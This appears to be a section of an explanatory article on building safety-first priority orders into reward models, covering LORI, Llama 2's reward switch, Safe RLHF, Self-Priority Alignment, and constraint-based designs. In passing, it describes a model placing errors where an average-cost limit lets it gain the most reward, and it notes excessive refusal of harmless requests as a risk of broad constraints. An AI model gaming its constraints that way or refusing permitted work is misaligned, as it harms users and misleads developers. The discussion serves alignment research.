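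A developer could test whether raters follow the rule by running the switching-point test with the errors marked and giving the rule to only half of them. If the rule works, the raters who received it should stop switching to B at large leads. Their choices would then record the developer's priority, which may differ from their own.

### Learning an order from choices

The method in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, called LORI, tries to recover a priority order that decision-makers already have. Earlier methods needed a list of attributes and worked out which came first. LORI learns the attributes too, in four steps:

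1. Set up two or more reward functions in a fixed order, without specifying what each one measures.
2. For each reward, calculate the probability that A is significantly better, that B is significantly better, or that the difference is too small to matter. Each reward has its own tolerance for small differences.
3. Combine these probabilities in order, so that a later reward counts only if every earlier one shows no significant difference.
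4. Adjust the rewards and tolerances until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

With two rewards, step 3 gives

$$P(A \succ B) = P(A \succ_1 B) + P(A \equiv_1 B)\,P(A \succ_2 B),$$

where $\succ_1$ means "significantly better on the first reward" and $\equiv_1$ means "not significantly different on it".

The first term is the floor described earlier, so A's chance of winning can't fall below it, however far B leads on the second reward. Two rewards are usually enough, because a third matters only when the responses are tied on the other two.

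The paper's first example is a simulation of cancer treatment. At each of 20 steps, a clinician either gives or withholds a treatment that shrinks the tumor but lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The first priority is to keep the average count at 5 or above, and the second is to keep the tumor small. The reward for the first priority stops rising at 5, so treatment plans that reach this level score equally on it and are ranked by tumor size.

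The researchers generated 1,000 noisy comparisons from this rule and fitted LORI and a single-reward model to them. On new comparisons, LORI predicted 92.4 percent correctly and the single-reward model 89.1 percent. They then trained treatment policies on the learned rewards. The simulated expert preferred LORI's policy to the clinicians' policy 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for the single-reward model's policy and 75.1 percent for the best possible policy.

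This test favors LORI because the comparisons came from LORI's own formula. Even so, the single reward's accuracy was only 3.3 points lower, not much more than the reported uncertainty in LORI's accuracy (2.7 points).

The second example uses real decisions about liver transplants in the United States in 2019, with 4,070 patients and about 2.5 million comparisons. The two attributes were benefit (how many days of life a transplant would add) and need (based on how long the patient would survive without one). Under the single reward, a day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however much the patients differed. LORI's first reward depended almost entirely on need, and its second almost entirely on benefit. According to the paper, once two patients differ by more than 65 days of need, the needier patient is guaranteed the organ, whatever the difference in benefit.

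The fitted formula gives need only a soft priority. A patient far ahead on need is more likely to be chosen, but this isn't guaranteed. The tolerance on the first reward is 0.8944 and each day of need adds 0.0139, so a gap of about 64 days gives the needier patient only an even chance of winning on need alone. This chance rises to 62 percent at 100 days and 87 percent at 200 days.

The order fits American practice, in which the sickest patients get the first offer and clinicians can turn an organ down to wait for a better match. But both models were linear in days, so the comparison does not test whether a single reward that rises steeply with need would explain the same decisions.

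Training with LORI's rewards also requires a method that can handle several rewards in order of priority. The researchers used such a method for the cancer example, but standard RLHF uses a single number for each response. None of these examples involved training a language model.

### A switch and a constraint

In 2023, two projects found ways to give safety priority and still end up with one number per response.

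For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, then switched between them:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < t, \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On an ordinary prompt, extra safety above the cutoff $t$ doesn't raise a response's score. The cutoff applies to each response rather than to the difference between two responses, so every response has a fixed score and preferences can't form cycles.

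The switch doesn't fully enforce the priority, though. With a cutoff of 0.15, for example, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.10 gets a reward of 0.10. A safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05, so it ranks below the unsafe one. On risky prompts, helpfulness has no influence, so a flat refusal and a careful, useful answer get the same reward if their safety scores are equal.

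Safe RLHF, from researchers at Peking University, had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One model learned a reward for helpfulness, and another learned a cost for harm. Training then looked for the highest average reward among policies whose average cost stayed within a limit. In practice, it maximized

$$\text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{cost}$$

and adjusted $\lambda$ along the way, raising it when the average cost was above the limit and lowering it when there was room to spare. So the method does use an exchange rate, but the developer sets the limit and training finds the rate.

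The constraint applies to the average cost, so it doesn't rule out any particular response. If 95 responses each have a cost of −1 and five each have a cost of +8, the total is −55, and the model is within a limit of zero despite five harmful responses. If a developer applied the same method to accuracy, with a limit of one error per ten responses, the model would make its errors where they let it add the most useful points. This is a reasonable way to manage small risks, but it is weaker than a rule never to trade accuracy for coverage.

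### Pairs that follow a priority order

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, put the priority into the training pairs instead. Their method, Self-Priority Alignment, uses no human raters. A language model judges its own responses on two attributes, such as harmlessness first and helpfulness second:

1. The model writes three or five responses to a prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 on both attributes.
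2. Using these responses and scores, it writes an improved response and scores that too.
3. The researchers drop the prompt unless the improved response beats all the others on both attributes. They also drop prompts where the scores vary too much or too little.
4. They pair up the remaining responses. The more harmless response is the chosen one, and helpfulness decides only if the two are level. The gaps on the two attributes must add up to at least a set minimum, between 2 and 4 points.
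5. They train the model on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization that corrects for length, and give more weight to pairs whose total scores are further apart.

Two of these steps weaken the priority. Step 3 ensures that the improved response always wins on both attributes, so the pairs that include it involve no conflict. With three original responses, that is half of all possible pairs. Step 5 adds the two scores. If the chosen response scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected one scores 7 and 7, both total 14. The pair then gets a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from it, even though the priority order would have made a difference there.

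The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. In the rows with ratios, the researchers built the training pairs from a weighted sum of the two scores. A ratio of 9:1 means that a point of harmlessness counts nine times as much as a point of helpfulness.

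| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Imitating the chosen responses only | 9.68 | 5.57 |
| Weighted sum, 6:4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted sum, 7:3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Weighted sum, 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weighted sum, 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Self-Criticism, in which the model critiques its own answers | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| Self-Priority Alignment | 9.90 | 7.14 |

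Self-Priority Alignment ties for the best harmlessness score and has the second-best helpfulness score. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second judge, it also showed clear gains over the original model on both attributes. In a check, four students agreed with GPT-4o on 76 to 94 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset and attribute.

But the advantage over weighted sums probably came from the improved responses and the filtering, not the priority order. The scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so two responses can differ by at most 9 points on helpfulness. At a 9:1 weighting, one point of harmlessness is worth 9 points of helpfulness, so the weighted sum ranks responses just as the lexical rule does, except for a tie in the most extreme case. The two methods also reached the same harmlessness score, so the priority order can't explain the gap of almost a point in helpfulness. Among the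 weighted sums, harmlessness fell when its weight rose from 7:3 to 8:2, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point don't mean much.

Huang and colleagues calculate an overall score for each method by weighting harmlessness 5, 10 or 20 times as heavily as helpfulness. Their own method scores highest at all three weights, but Self-Criticism would score highest at any weight below about 2.2. They suspect that Self-Criticism scores higher on helpfulness because it answers some harmful requests that it should refuse.

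The gain in helpfulness didn't always carry over to new prompts. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the model scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness on one unfamiliar dataset, JailbreakTrigger. On another, WildGuard, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. A developer who puts harmlessness strictly first would accept that result, but it means the method doesn't reliably improve one without reducing the other.

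### Constraints for some objectives, weights for the rest

In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) propose dividing objectives into constraints and soft preferences. The system first removes every option that violates a constraint, such as one that reveals private data. It then picks the remaining option that best satisfies soft preferences like helpfulness and style, which can trade off against each other.

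A constraint resembles a lexical rule but behaves differently once both responses pass or both fail.

| Errors in the two responses | Lexical, quality first | Constraint: no errors | Constraint: at most one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has none, B has one | A | A | Whichever is better on soft preferences |
| A has one, B has two | A | Neither | A |
| A has two, B has three | A | Neither | Neither |

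When no response passes, the system has to do something else, such as admit uncertainty, ask a question, refuse, or hand over to a person. Zhou and colleagues count each of these as a separate option to choose from. A rater comparing two responses can't record that neither passes unless the rater is allowed to reject both.

Which constraints apply depends on the situation. Summarizing a document may be harmless if the user owns it, but not if it contains someone else's private data. Zhou and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can't handle such cases if its only inputs are the scores. If two options have the same scores in both situations but the right choice differs, the sum must choose wrongly in one situation. The proof is correct, but it is an argument for giving the scoring model information about the situation. Weights that change with the situation would also avoid the problem.

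They accept a single score if it ranks options much as people would, rarely leads to a violation, and both remain true under unusual conditions. They also suggest asking raters to record why they preferred one response and whether either response broke a constraint. This would especially help with trade-offs, because "A chosen, because B has a serious error" gives much more information than "A chosen".

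The paper is a proposal without experiments. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal's main risk is excessive caution, because a system with too broad a constraint will refuse harmless requests. The protection may also never switch on if the component that decides which constraints apply misclassifies the situation. The paper proposes testing systems on pairs of similar requests in different contexts, and counting unnecessary refusals as well as violations.

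### What strictness costs

Under a strict priority, the second objective matters only when scores on the first are tied. Self-Priority Alignment uses whole-number scores, which tie often enough for helpfulness to affect the result. A typical reward model gives decimal scores, which almost never tie, so the second objective would have almost no influence.

Rounding the score makes it possible to ignore small differences without creating cycles, because responses that round to the same value are tied. A cap, like the one on white blood cells in the cancer example, also avoids cycles. Ignoring any difference below a set tolerance, however, can lead to the cycles that threshold raters produce. The drawback of rounding is that it creates sharp cutoffs. If a developer rounds precision to the nearest 10 percent, responses at 94 and 96 percent end up in different groups, while responses at 86 and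 94 percent count as equal.

Noise in the first score causes a more serious problem. Suppose a program estimates the number of errors in each response, with noise that has a standard deviation of half an error. B has 5 more useful points than A, and the program counts these points correctly. The table shows how often each rule would pick A.

| Rule | Neither response has an error | B has one error |
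|---|---|---|
| Strict: fewer estimated errors wins | 50% | 92% |
| An error costs 21 points | 37% | 86% |
| An error costs 6 points | 12% | 59% |
| Threshold: ignore estimated gaps up to 1.5 errors | 2% | 24% |

When neither response has an error, B is better because it has more useful points. Yet the strict rule picks A half the time, because noise makes the two error estimates differ slightly and the rule always follows that difference. Halving the noise would lower the other figures in that column but leave the strict rule at 50 percent. Lighter penalties lose fewer useful points but let through more responses with a real error. How strict a rule should be therefore depends partly on how well the scorer detects errors, and human raters and reward models both miss many of them.

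The pairs in Self-Priority Alignment have the same weakness. If one response scores 8 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 9, the method chooses the first. A one-point difference in harmlessness, as rated by the model that wrote the responses, outweighs a six-point difference in helpfulness. Training also gives this pair a lot of weight because the total scores are far apart (11 and 16).

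### The case for graded weights

Developers can get much of what they want from a strict priority by giving the higher-priority criterion a heavy weight. Huang and colleagues prove a version of Kohli and Jedidi's result for their own method. For scores from 1 to 10, their general bound is a weight above 20, although any weight above 9 is enough when the scores are whole numbers. A weighted sum also works with ordinary reward-model training, never produces cycles, and lets the developer reduce the weight if the scorer proves unreliable.

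Weights also fit what many developers probably believe. Someone who says that accuracy comes first may still accept a misspelled name for 60 useful points, or a slightly higher risk of a minor error for much better answers. A lexical rule would misrepresent that willingness to trade. Even a strict priority between finished responses becomes some exchange rate once training averages a single score over uncertain outcomes.

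The main argument against weights is the finite-range problem. An error penalty of 21 points stops protecting accuracy once training produces a response with a larger lead in useful points. Capping the total credit for useful points at 20 fixes this, because the penalty then outweighs them however long the response is. But the cap also leaves little reward for a thorough answer when the user wants one.

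Weights are also harder to explain and check than constraints. An auditor can test "Never reveal private data" one response at a time, but a weight of 21 means little unless the auditor knows the scale of everything else. Constraints are therefore better suited to a few serious failures that people can detect reliably, such as a dangerous dosage. For minor factual errors, which raters often miss and disagree about, a graded weight seems better because it limits the damage when the score is wrong.
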